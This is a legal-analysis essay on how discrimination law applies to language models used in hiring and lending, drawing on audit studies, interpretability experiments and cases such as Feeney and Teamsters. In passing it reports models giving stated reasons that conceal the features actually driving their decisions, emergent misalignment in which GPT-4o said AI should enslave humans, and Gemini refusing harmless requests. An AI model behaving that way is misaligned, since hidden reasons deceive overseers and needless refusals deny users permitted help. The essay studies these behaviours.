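A rejected applicant can make a prima facie case without knowing that a model was involved, by showing that she was qualified and that the employer preferred someone outside her group. But these facts are weaker evidence of discrimination when a model was involved. In *Furnco Construction Corp. v. Waters* (1978), the Supreme Court explained that courts presume discrimination from unexplained rejections because people, especially in business, seldom act without any reason. A language model's answers vary between runs, so an unexplained rejection may be an accident. A paired test with repeated runs can distinguish discrimination from chance, provided that the auditor uses the same version of the model and the same prompt as the employer.

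At the second step, the employer might answer that the tool scored her 58 and the pass mark was 60, but this only restates the rejection in numbers. The Court held in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981) that the explanation must be clear and reasonably specific, so that the claimant has a fair chance to rebut it. The employer could give a better explanation by citing a requirement in the tool's instructions that she did not meet, such as a licence. It could also offer the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which tends to be specific and fluent and to make no mention of race.

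*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested how far the reasons a model gives can be trusted. The researchers asked seven models to decide on job applicants, loans and university admissions. A language model proposed features that might affect the decisions, and the researchers created two versions of each application, one with more of the feature and one with less. They looked for features that changed decisions significantly more often in one direction than the other, and checked whether the model had cited the feature as a reason. They counted a bias as unmentioned if the model cited the feature in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

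In hiring, five of the seven models had an unmentioned preference for women, and five had one for applicants whose applications signaled Black identity, mostly through names. The gaps were about 3 to 5 percentage points. On loans, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. One pair of loan applications had identical finances and differed only in a sentence about religion. The model called the debt an insurmountable problem in one answer and said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it in the other.

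A claimant could use such a pair at the third step. If a manager explains the same facts in two incompatible ways depending on who the applicant is, a court may well disbelieve both explanations. With a model, the auditor can produce both explanations on demand.

The method is fairly reliable at finding unmentioned biases. When Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to follow a bias secretly, they detected the bias 85% of the time, and never mistook an openly stated bias for a hidden one. The method is less reliable at isolating the cause, since the rewritten applications may differ in more than the intended feature. Arcuschin and colleagues present each result as a candidate for further audit rather than a finding of discrimination.

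Mentioning a trait does not prove that the model relied on it. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, Grok often noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. An auditor who searched the text for references to race would therefore flag Grok and clear GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1 had racial preferences in hiring and admissions that it did not mention. A model's written reasoning is enough at the second step, where the employer only has to produce a reason, but it is poor evidence of why the model decided as it did.

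Proving that the model's reasoning was wrong may not prove pretext, because pretext ordinarily means that the employer gave a reason it did not believe. Many federal appeals courts accept a mistaken reason if the employer honestly believed it. A recruiter who trusted the model's explanation has not lied. This defence is weaker once the employer has seen an audit showing that the explanations change with the applicant's name.

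### When a proxy stands in for the trait

Most audits change an applicant's name as a proxy for race, and a model can find many other proxies in a résumé or a loan file. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes proxy capacity, which is how well a feature reveals the trait, from proxy use, which is how much the feature affects the decision. For example, a photograph reveals skin colour, but a face-recognition system does not necessarily use that information to anyone's disadvantage.

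In the United States, whether using a feature such as a postcode counts as disparate treatment or disparate impact depends mainly on why someone adopted it. Companies that refused to serve certain neighbourhoods because of the residents' race were treating people differently by race, even though their maps showed only streets. If a lender uses postcodes for some other reason and this happens to exclude more Black borrowers, it raises a question of disparate impact.

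The Fifth Circuit drew this line in *Domanic v. Christian Brothers Automotive Corporation* (2026). Christian Brothers, a chain of car-repair shops, grants franchises only to practising Christians, and it turned down Evan Domanic, who is Jewish by both ancestry and religion. He sued under a statute that forbids racial but not religious discrimination. The court held that the religious rule was not in itself racial discrimination. The company's franchisees included at least two ethnic Jews. The claim would have gone to a jury if there had been any evidence that the rule was a cover for excluding people of Jewish ancestry.

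A model can adopt a proxy without anyone using it as a pretext, because nobody selects the feature. The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, whose account Weerts and colleagues summarise, therefore ask why the feature is predictive. Suppose a health insurer's algorithm charges more to members of a support group for Huntington's disease. Membership predicts high costs only because it indicates the gene that causes the disease, so this is proxy discrimination. Suppose instead that a hiring algorithm rewards a wide vocabulary, and that education both widens vocabulary and makes people less religious. The algorithm would disadvantage religious applicants, but Prince and Schwarcz would not call this proxy discrimination, because vocabulary would predict good work through its link to education, not religion. They place both cases under disparate impact, so even the worst proxies do not count as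 disparate treatment in their account.

Their test suits systems trained to predict a known outcome, such as insurance claims. A general language model that screens résumés usually hasn't been trained on data about who did well in the job, so there may be no predictive power to trace. A better question for such a model is whether the feature affects the decision through the trait. A lower score for graduates of Howard University could reflect a judgement about the university's prestige or an inference that the applicant is Black. Only the second case resembles that of an employer who infers an applicant's race from their name and acts on it.

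### Is a trait inside the model "used"?

Researchers can partly answer that question by looking inside the model. As a model reads a text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and treated the direction from one average to the other as the model's representation of race. They did the same for sex. Then, as the model decided on each applicant, they shifted its activations to the midpoint between the two averages along each direction.

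The gaps in interview rates, which had reached 12%, typically fell below 1% and always below 2.5%, even though the researchers had found the directions in a separate set of invented scenarios. This is good evidence that the models were using race and sex. The experiment applies the but-for test to the model's internal representation of the applicant instead of the text.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found a representation that did not affect the model's decisions. They gave Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically white. Approval rates and the model's confidence were the same for both groups, but the difference between its internal representations of the two groups grew from layer to layer until just before the end.

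They then multiplied the average difference between the groups' activations by factors of 5 to 40 and added it to the model's activations as it processed individual applications. Doing this at the sensitive middle layers reversed nearly all decisions. Moving white applicants' activations towards the Black average changed many decisions, but moving Black applicants' activations towards the white average had little effect. In another model, Qwen2.5, the second change had the larger effect.

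Other researchers have found the same split between what a model represents and what it does. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), a user's race and gender changed the model's internal estimate of the user's expertise but had little effect on its answers, while signs of social class affected both.

If a model represents a trait but the representation doesn't change its decisions, that is not disparate treatment, just as an interviewer who notices an applicant's race but gives it no weight has not discriminated. The mortgage study amplified the signal for race to many times the strength of anything in a real application, so the result shows only that the model could act on race.

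The representation is still a reason to retest the model whenever the setting changes. Tripathy and Buckmann found that a second language model could rewrite the prompt until Gemma disfavoured Black names, even though the prompt didn't ask for biased decisions. A small amount of extra training had a similar effect. An employer could write such a prompt by accident, and the disparate treatment would begin at that point.

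For the motivating-factor provision, an auditor would want to know how much weight the trait has in a decision. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) estimates this by giving models candidate profiles with measured qualifications and stated traits, then calculating how much weight each qualification and trait has in each hiring decision. It also reports that alignment training, a part of post-training, changed how models represent these traits internally. The change raised the hiring odds associated with race and gender and lowered those associated with disability. Such a weight is about as close as an audit can get to measuring a "factor", but whether it can be "motivating" is a legal question.

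### Direct discrimination in Britain and Europe

The nearest equivalent of disparate treatment in British and European law is direct discrimination, which requires no discriminatory motive. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) notes that direct discrimination therefore covers more cases than the American doctrine. Defendants can rarely justify it. For instance, the EU's Court of Justice stopped insurers from using sex to set premiums, even though sex helps to predict claims.

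The leading British case is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). The council gave free swimming to people who had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. A man of 61 had to pay, while a woman of the same age did not. The council wanted to help pensioners and had no wish to disadvantage men, but the House of Lords held that it had discriminated directly, because the man would have swum free but for his sex.

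Under *Johnson Controls*, good motives are also no defense, so US and European law treat rules that name the trait similarly. They differ more over neutral features that nobody chose for their link to a trait. In Europe, such a feature can count as direct discrimination if it is "inextricably linked" to the trait. Weerts and colleagues explain that British judges require an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the trait, though not everyone with the trait must be disadvantaged. The pension age met this test because it made only men pay.

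British and American law could treat Amazon's old recruiting system differently. The system marked down graduates of women's colleges. If only women attended those colleges, the penalty fell only on women, and a British tribunal could find direct discrimination even if nobody at the company knew about it. The penalty would need to have significantly influenced the outcome, but it would not have to be the main cause. An American claimant would need evidence of someone's intent or would have to argue disparate impact. The system also penalized mentions of a women's sports team, but that might not count as direct discrimination in Britain, because a male coach could list one too.

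Names fit the test badly, because a penalty on a name that is more common among Black people also falls on some white people. The EU's Court of Justice is more flexible than British courts. It has said that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous religious or political symbols may be direct discrimination, even though some people would wear them for political reasons. But it has also held that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin, and a name seems to be no better evidence.

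Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue that some algorithms discriminate directly, and they find two grounds for this in European case law. One is the inextricably linked criterion. The other is what they call subjective discrimination, where the trait plays a part in a decision-maker's thinking, consciously or not. Subjective discrimination would suit name effects much better, because it does not require a perfect match between name and race. However, judges have developed it by intuition in cases about human decision-makers. Weerts and colleagues, who include all three scholars, leave it aside because the cases provide no clear test that could apply to a machine.

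### Can a court judge a model's reasons?

The most serious objection to calling a difference in a model's answers disparate treatment is that a model is not an actor whose reasons the law can judge. "Because of" in Title VII and "on grounds of" in European law both concern the reason for a person's treatment, and a reason is more than a cause. In the British case *B v A*, a manager dismissed an employee after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that she would have kept her job if she had not been a woman. The tribunal accepted that her sex was part of the background but found that the reason for the dismissal was the break-up.

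Tribunals can distinguish a manager's reasons from other causes of a decision because they can ask what the manager was thinking. In a model, every input that changes the output is a cause in the same sense, and nothing marks some of them as reasons. A court would then have to treat either every causal influence as a reason, which would make the rule stricter for software than for people, or none. On this view, a gap that nobody intended belongs under disparate impact, where courts can examine the practice without attributing intent to the model.

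The reply is weaker than it seems, because the law already judges rules, and rules have no reasons of their own. In the Eastleigh pool case, the House of Lords looked at the criterion the council used to set prices and held the council responsible for applying it. An employer that lets a model decide is also applying the model's criteria, whatever they are. If an auditor can state the criterion, such as a penalty for women's colleges, a court can judge it without examining the model's reasoning.

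The council, however, could read its own price list, whereas no one at an employer can tell by inspecting a model that a certain name lowers an applicant's chances by a few points under one prompt and not under another. To call that effect intentional, an American court would need evidence that someone knew about it and continued anyway. A paired test that the employer never saw does not provide that evidence.

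## Can a developer's intent be inferred from how a model behaves?

A model's behaviour is weak evidence of what its developer wanted. Courts infer intent from patterns of decisions, but they developed that reasoning for organisations whose staff made each decision. A language model can pick up a preference that nobody at the company chose, so proof of intent has to come mostly from records of how the company trained and instructed the model.

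### "Because of" and "in spite of"

Someone can know about an unequal effect without intending it. Massachusetts used to give veterans a lifelong preference for state civil service jobs, ranking any veteran who passed the exam above every non-veteran, whatever their scores. Few women had served in the military, so the rule shut many women out of the most sought-after jobs. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Personnel Administrator of Mass. v. Feeney* (1979).

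The Court first found that the rule did not sort people by sex, openly or covertly, because it also disadvantaged many men. Justice Stevens counted about 1.9 million men and 3 million women without the preference. The Court then asked whether the legislature had meant to disadvantage women. The legislators could foresee the effect, since they must have known that most veterans were men. But the Court held that awareness is not enough for a discriminatory purpose, and that the decision-maker must have chosen or reaffirmed the policy at least partly "because of" its harm to the group, not merely "in spite of" it.

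Foreseeable harm is still evidence of intent. When a rule makes harm inevitable, a court may draw a strong inference that the legislature wanted it, although the Court warned that "an inference is a working tool, not a synonym for proof". In the Massachusetts case, the rule's history was evidence against that inference. Justice Marshall dissented, arguing that a legislature may want both to help one group and to hold back another, and that choosing such an extreme preference showed that this one did. *Intent & Equal Protection* (1983), a law review article, argued that the decision had made the intent standard virtually useless as a test of race and gender discrimination.

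*Feeney* interprets the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds governments and not private companies. But its distinction between acting because of an effect and acting in spite of it fits an AI developer's position well. Developers know that web text contains stereotypes but train on it because they need the volume, so they accept any resulting preference in spite of its effects. A developer who told raters to reward answers that favour women would have produced a preference because of its effects.

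### Circumstantial evidence of purpose

Two years earlier, in *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Corp* (1977), the Court had listed the kinds of evidence that can reveal a purpose. A non-profit developer wanted to build low-cost housing in a Chicago suburb, but the suburb refused to change the site's zoning, which allowed only single-family homes. Minorities made up 18% of the area's population but 40% of the income groups eligible for the housing. The Court said a disproportionate impact like this is a starting point but seldom settles whether the purpose was discriminatory. The table pairs each kind of evidence with a possible counterpart at an AI company.

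| Evidence in *Arlington Heights* | Counterpart at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Unequal impact | A gap between groups in an audit |
| Historical background | Similar gaps in the company's earlier models, and its response to them |
| Sequence of events before the decision | Dated changes to training data, rater guidelines and system prompts |
| Departures from normal procedure | A change that skipped the usual review |
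| Decisions that go against the factors normally considered important | Keeping a change that made the model less accurate |
| Statements, minutes and reports from the time | Design documents, instructions to raters, staff messages |

An outside auditor can measure a model's impact on different groups by questioning the model. Nearly all other evidence of intent is in the developer's files, which a claimant usually gets only through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents.

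The claimants in *Arlington Heights* lost because the record contained little evidence that race had motivated the suburb's refusal to rezone. The suburb had zoned the area for single-family homes since 1959, followed its usual procedure and held two extra hearings. If the claimants had proved that race was one of the motives, the suburb would have had to show that it would have refused anyway.

### When statistics can prove intent

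Sometimes a disparate impact is so extreme that it provides most of the evidence of intent. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the federal government sued a trucking company under Title VII for keeping Black and Spanish-surnamed workers out of its long-distance driving jobs, which paid more than its other jobs. In March 1971 the company had 1,828 long-distance drivers, of whom eight were Black and five had Spanish surnames. It had hired all eight Black drivers after the litigation began. None of the 374 long-distance drivers at its two Los Angeles terminals was Black.

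The Court rejected the company's argument that statistics can never establish even a prima facie case of discrimination, but it noted that the government also had testimony about more than 40 specific incidents. In one, a personnel officer told a dockworker that he had a strike against him because he was "a Chicano". In *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, decided the same year, the Court again accepted that statistical disparities in a workforce can make a prima facie case.

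The Court explained in a footnote that fair hiring will ordinarily, over time, produce a workforce that roughly resembles the local population, so a gross and lasting imbalance is often a "telltale sign" of purposeful discrimination unless the employer can explain it. This reasoning assumes that few innocent causes could produce so large an imbalance. It also relies on people having made the decisions. Managers filled hundreds of driving jobs over several years, and they could see whom they were turning away.

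An auditor who collects 10,000 answers from one model has observed the output of a single trained system, not 10,000 choices by the developer's staff. A large sample can therefore rule out chance but not an accident of training. In *Teamsters*, the government had to prove that discrimination was the company's regular practice and not a series of isolated acts. A model's preference is regular almost by definition, even if nobody wanted it, so regularity alone does not show the developer's intent.

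A developer could also borrow a defence from these cases and argue that its model inherited a preference from text that other people wrote. In *Hazelwood*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer must have the chance to show that its imbalance came from hiring before Title VII applied to it. The trucking company tried a version of this argument, blaming low staff turnover, and lost because it had gone on hiring white drivers. A developer that trains a new model every few months also keeps making new choices. But one of those choices is to reuse the same web text, which shows that the developer accepts what the text contains more than that it wants it.

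### Four sources of the same preference

A group preference can come from the training text, unrelated training, deliberate choice, or the tastes of the people who rate answers during post-training. Researchers have traced political preferences to particular training stages more often than other preferences. Political views are not protected traits under Title VII, but they are subject to the same training.

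*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared models' answers to survey questions with those of the American public. The answers of models trained only to predict text were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate views. The answers of OpenAI's models trained on human feedback had shifted towards those of liberal, richer and better-educated respondents. These groups resembled the raters OpenAI described in its account of the training, so the raters' tastes are a plausible cause of the shift, although the comparison does not prove it.

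In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training, to score true statements higher than false ones. The reward models then tended to score left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones. A company that trained for honesty in this way could get a political preference it didn't intend. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, after training on code with hidden security flaws, sometimes responded to unrelated questions with claims that AI should enslave humans.

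A model's political leaning is also easy to change deliberately. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, moved a model's political answers in a chosen direction by training it on a modest amount of partisan text. Rozado also gave political tests to 24 chat models from a range of developers, and most leaned left. That pattern fits a shared cause better than separate decisions by each developer to favour one side. Similarly, in the exchange rates between lives described earlier, models from American and Chinese companies ranked racial groups in much the same way.

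For protected traits, the most direct evidence comes from *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, which found that alignment training changed how much weight models gave these traits in hiring decisions. This places the change in post-training but does not identify its cause, because raters' tastes, unexpected generalisation and deliberate tuning can all act at that stage.

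### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much finding a gap should change an auditor's belief about intent. In an invented example, an auditor thinks before testing a model that there is a 5% chance its developer deliberately gave it a certain preference. She expects to find a gap in 90% of models whose developers wanted one and in 30% of the rest, because training often produces gaps by accident.

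Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 models have a deliberate group preference, and that an audit finds a gap between groups in 45 of those 50 and in 285 of the other 950. The probability that an observed gap is deliberate is then 45 / (45 + 285), or about 14%. Finding the gap nearly triples the probability from 5%, but a claimant in a civil case needs more than 50%.

The same calculation shows why the inference worked in *Teamsters*. With the same 5% starting point, if only 1% of fair employers ended up with so few minority drivers, the probability of intent would be 45 / (45 + 9.5), or 83%. For recent language models, though, the 30% figure may be too low, since most of the models Gao and colleagues tested favoured Black names. If accidents of training produce such a gap in 60% of models, the probability of intent is 7%.

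Further evidence changes the 14% estimate by different amounts. The next table shows the effect of learning when the gap appeared and, if it appeared only after post-training, the effect of adding one more piece of evidence.

| New evidence | Chance of seeing it if deliberate | Chance if not | Probability of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap already existed before post-training | 20% | 60% | falls from 14% to 5% |
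| The gap appeared only after post-training | 80% | 40% | rises from 14% to 24% |
| Internal instructions to favour the group | 50% | 1% | rises from 24% to 94% |
| No such instructions after a full search | 50% | 99% | falls from 24% to 14% |
| The developer receives the audit and releases its next model with the same gap | 90% | 60% | rises from 24% to 32% |

Only the internal instructions raise the estimate above 50%. A company that did not want a preference would rarely write instructions to create one, but it might well fail to fix a gap because the repair is difficult or it doubts the audit. These figures also depend on the assumption that the pieces of evidence are independent, given whether the preference was deliberate. In practice they may overlap, so the auditor should not simply multiply their effects together.

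Comparing a model before and after post-training is also difficult. Many developers do not release the earlier version, so only they can test it. Even when outsiders can test it, the results can be unclear. The models that Rozado tested without post-training gave answers near the political centre on average, but many were incoherent because such models continue a text and do not reliably answer questions.

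### Gemini and Grok

In two well-known cases, the companies themselves told the public what they had intended. In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini drew historical figures, including Vikings and America's founders, as the wrong race. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, and a senior vice president, Prabhakar Raghavan, published an explanation.

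Raghavan said the problem had two causes. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, so that a request for football players, for example, would not produce only one ethnicity, but it had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive. A critic looking at the images and refusals could easily have thought they came from a single policy. By Google's account, the company intended the diversity in ordinary pictures, but not the historical errors or the refusals.

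In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, to direct Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic, and had bypassed the company's review process. xAI then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

Grok's behaviour was better evidence of a deliberate act than most audit results are. The topic appeared suddenly and had nothing to do with the questions, which would be unusual for a preference learned from text. But users could not tell from the replies whether the company's leaders, one employee or an intruder was responsible. Under *Arlington Heights*, departures from normal procedure, such as the missed review, count as evidence of an improper purpose. Here the missed review suggests that whoever changed the prompt had such a purpose,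 but it is also some evidence that the company did not share it.

Google and xAI both had an interest in calling what happened a mistake. A court would want the tuning instructions and the record of prompt changes as well as the public explanations.

### Published principles

Developers now publish some of their intentions in documents such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. If a developer used such a document to instruct a model to prefer one racial group, a claimant would have close to direct evidence of intent. A promise to treat everyone fairly would be much weaker evidence for the developer. In *Teamsters*, the trucking company answered the government's statistics mainly with general statements that it hired only the best-qualified applicants, and the Court held that assurances of good faith could not defeat a strong statistical case.

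The promise still has some value, because both companies admit that training can miss its target. A gap that contradicts the published principles might therefore come from a failure of training or from an unpublished instruction. Rater guidelines and training data from the same period could help a court decide which. Suppose a company deliberately writes a principle that its model should take special care with vulnerable people, and the model generalises this into higher scores for applicants from poorer ethnic groups. Writing the principle would not prove that the company wanted those scores.

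### Knowing about a bias and leaving it in place

Once an auditor has sent a developer paired-test results that show a gap between groups, the developer can no longer claim ignorance of it. *Feeney* covers policies that a decision-maker "reaffirmed" as well as those it first selected, so releasing a new model with the same gap could count as reaffirming it. Intent still depends on why the developer kept the gap. A developer that leaves it because repairs would make the model less accurate has acted in spite of the effect, while one whose staff write that they like the result and want to keep it has acted because of the effect.

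A claimant has a better argument under the Court's first question, whether the rule itself sorts people by the trait. In *Feeney*, veteran status explained the unequal result in Massachusetts without reference to sex, but the Court accepted that an impact with no plausible neutral explanation would reveal a covert classification. A well-designed paired test leaves few neutral explanations. On this argument, a firm that has seen the test results and keeps using the model is knowingly applying a criterion based on race, much as the Los Angeles water department knowingly charged women more. The firm would reply that it adopted a general-purpose model, not a racial rule, and that the name may have signalled class or age. A court would have to decide which description fits, and the firm's knowledge would matter far more under the claimant's.

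Under Title VII, proof that an employer recklessly ignored a known risk does not replace proof of intent, but it can increase the damages. A claimant who has proved intentional discrimination can recover punitive damages if the employer acted with malice or "reckless indifference" to her federally protected rights. In *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999), the Supreme Court explained that this standard depends on whether the employer knew it might be breaking federal law. An audit that the employer ignored is useful evidence of that knowledge.

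Under some other statutes, a defendant can be liable for failing to act on a known problem. In *Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education* (1999), the Court held that a school receiving federal money can be liable when it responds with deliberate indifference to known sexual harassment. A claimant would have to persuade a court to extend that rule from harassment to a biased model.

Any rule that penalizes developers for what they know about their models also gives them a reason not to test those models. A developer that never runs a paired test has fewer damaging documents to hand over, so a rule based on knowledge works best alongside a duty to test or a standard that does not require intent.

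### Executive Order 14319

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, makes developers' intent part of the United States government's purchasing rules. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions accurately, regardless of what the developer intended. Under the second, ideological neutrality, developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily find out about them.

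The order defines "diversity, equity, and inclusion" to include discrimination by race or sex, so a deliberate group preference could fall under it. One of its examples, which matches the Gemini case, is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. The order attributes these images to training that put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy. The order creates no rights for private parties, so a rejected job applicant could not sue under it. The penalty is that a vendor pays the cost of removing its model if an agency ends the contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not correct the problem in time.

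Vendors can comply with the order's neutrality principle by disclosing their ideological judgments through a system prompt, specification, evaluations or similar documents. A developer that published a principle favouring one side of a political dispute would therefore have a better defence than one that trained the same view into its model without disclosing it. Even with disclosure, the model would still have to be truthful.

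*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from OMB, the White House budget office, requires agencies to obtain from every vendor an acceptable use policy, resources for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a document summarizing the model, its training data or the wider system. These would probably not have revealed the developer's purpose in the Gemini or Grok case. Agencies may also request system prompts, details of training and the results of bias tests, including tests with paired prompts on political topics. This information would be much more useful, since Google's tuning was part of training and the Grok change was in a system prompt.

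Hickok, who heads research at the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects to vendors evaluating themselves. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), Hickok reports that a coalition including the center sent the budget office examples of conspiratorial and inflammatory answers from Grok, but the government kept expanding its use of Grok. These outputs are good evidence under the truth-seeking principle, but they do not show what xAI intended.

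Vendors have objected to the word "intentionally". In June 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, published a draft contract clause that would ban contractors from intentionally embedding ideological judgments through methods such as the selection of training data. *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), from a group that represents small technology firms, replied that every developer selects training data intentionally, so almost every model would break the rule. One answer, based on *Feeney*, is that choosing data on purpose is different from choosing it in order to produce a political slant. But the order does not define "intentionally", so a vendor cannot be sure that an agency would read the word this way.

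The association argues more convincingly that a firm building on someone else's open-weight model cannot prove that nobody embedded a judgment in it. CGP (2026), an association of government contractors, makes a similar point about companies that integrate or use other firms' models. These companies never saw the training decisions, and the budget office concedes that the information available depends on how close a vendor is to the original developer.

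The GSA's final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that it omits most of the earlier language about ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design and train a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can run its own tests for bias, and contractors must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. An agency can check all of this without deciding what anyone intended. The Pentagon has kept closer to the order. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a memo of 20 October treats the order's principles as mandatory and gives purchasing staff templates for the documents that vendors must supply.

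A developer that wanted to show compliance with the intent rule could keep dated versions of its rater guidelines, data selection criteria and system prompts, with the reasons for each change. It could also run the same paired tests before and after each stage of training and keep the results. If a gap appeared after training on code, for example, and the guidelines from that month did not mention the group, the gap would more likely be accidental than intended. A reseller could only pass on the records the developer agreed to share.

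## How large must a disparity be before it counts as evidence?

A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof of intent, so it relies more on statistics. No single number determines whether a disparity counts as evidence. Federal agencies have treated an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Courts more often ask whether chance could explain the gap, and some also ask whether the gap is large enough to matter. These tests date from a time of written exams and paper applications, and they can mislead an auditor who can ask a model the same question a million times.

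### Identifying the practice

Under section 703(k), the claimant has to connect the disparity to a particular employment practice, so an unbalanced workforce is not enough. *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) shows why the choice of practice matters. A Connecticut state agency required employees to pass a written exam to become permanent supervisors. About 54% of the 48 Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of the 259 white candidates. The agency then promoted 11 Black candidates (23% of those who took the exam) and 35 white candidates (14%). It argued that this favourable "bottom line" defeated the claim.

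The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, and that promoting some Black employees did nothing for those the exam had eliminated. Justice Powell dissented, arguing that disparate impact is a theory about groups, so a court should look at how the group fared overall. Under the majority's rule, an employer cannot defend a biased résumé screener by showing that its recruiters corrected the imbalance in interviews.

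The claimants in *Teal* challenged the exam as a whole and did not have to find the questions that caused the gap. A language model that gives each applicant one score resembles such an exam. The 1991 rule for processes whose elements cannot be separated also supports assessing the model as a whole, since nobody can match its billions of internal numbers to individual hiring criteria. Under a memorandum that Congress designated as the rule's official history, for example, a court may analyse height and weight requirements as one practice when together they measure strength.

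A screening tool has parts outside the model, such as the criteria in the system prompt, the pass mark and the order in which the software lists applicants. Suppose the prompt tells the model to mark down gaps in employment. The employer could delete that line and rerun the tool on the same applicants. If group B's selection rate rose from 15% to 19%, the instruction would be the practice to challenge. An outside claimant usually cannot run this experiment without discovery, so her argument for treating the tool as one practice is stronger before she obtains the prompt than after.

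In either case, the practice is the model as the employer used it for a particular job, including its prompt and pass mark. If the vendor replaced the model halfway through the year, combining the decisions of both versions could hide a disparity in one of them.

### The four-fifths rule

The 0.8 threshold comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the EEOC (1978) issued jointly with the Justice Department, the Labor Department and the Civil Service Commission. It applies to the impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

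The agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, their term for disparate impact. The hypothetical résumé screener selected 20% of group A and 15% of group B, so its ratio is 0.75, which is below four-fifths.

The Guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the result is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the applicant pool unusual. When an employer has too few applicants for a reliable answer, the agencies may consider evidence from similar employers that use the procedure in the same way. This provision suits AI tools because a vendor may sell one product to hundreds of small firms.

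Under the Guidelines' bottom-line policy, the agencies will not usually take action over one stage of a selection process if the process as a whole has no adverse impact. This policy covers only enforcement by the agencies, so an employer could satisfy them and still lose to a private claimant under *Teal*.

The four-fifths rule has never been the legal definition of discrimination, as Raghavan and Kim (2026) explain in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, but software developers often treat it as one. Courts sometimes accept a ratio below 0.8 as a prima facie case, and a ratio above 0.8 does not clear the employer. The EEOC repeated in its guidance on AI selection tools, *Title VII and AI* (2023), that the rule is only a rule of thumb and does not replace a test of statistical significance.

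The ratio also depends heavily on how selective the employer is. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails the rule with a ratio of 0.75, although its gap is only half a percentage point, while the second passes with 0.81 despite a gap of 17 points. Counting rejections instead of selections also changes the ratio. The résumé screener rejects 80% of group A and 85% of group B, a ratio of 0.94.

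*An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, an early statistical study, found that the rule can often lead to large errors, both false alarms and missed disparities. Small samples cause many of the false alarms. If a fair tool gives every applicant a 20% chance of selection and considers 50 people from each group, one group's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's by chance about 56% of the time. With 100,000 people in each group and selection rates of 20% and 17%, a tool would pass with a ratio of 0.85, even though it selected 3,000 fewer people from one group and chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

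### Two or three standard deviations

Courts usually deal with chance by counting standard deviations. The Supreme Court took this approach in *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a constitutional case about grand juries in a Texas county where 79.1% of the population was Mexican American. Over 11 years the county had summoned 870 people, of whom 339 were Mexican American. If n is the number of people chosen, p the group's share of the pool and x the number chosen from the group, then

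z = (np − x) / √(np(1 − p))

Random selection would have produced about 688 Mexican Americans, with a standard deviation of about 12. The actual number was 29 standard deviations lower. The Court said that in large samples a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. It applied the same standard to employment a few months later in *Hazelwood*.

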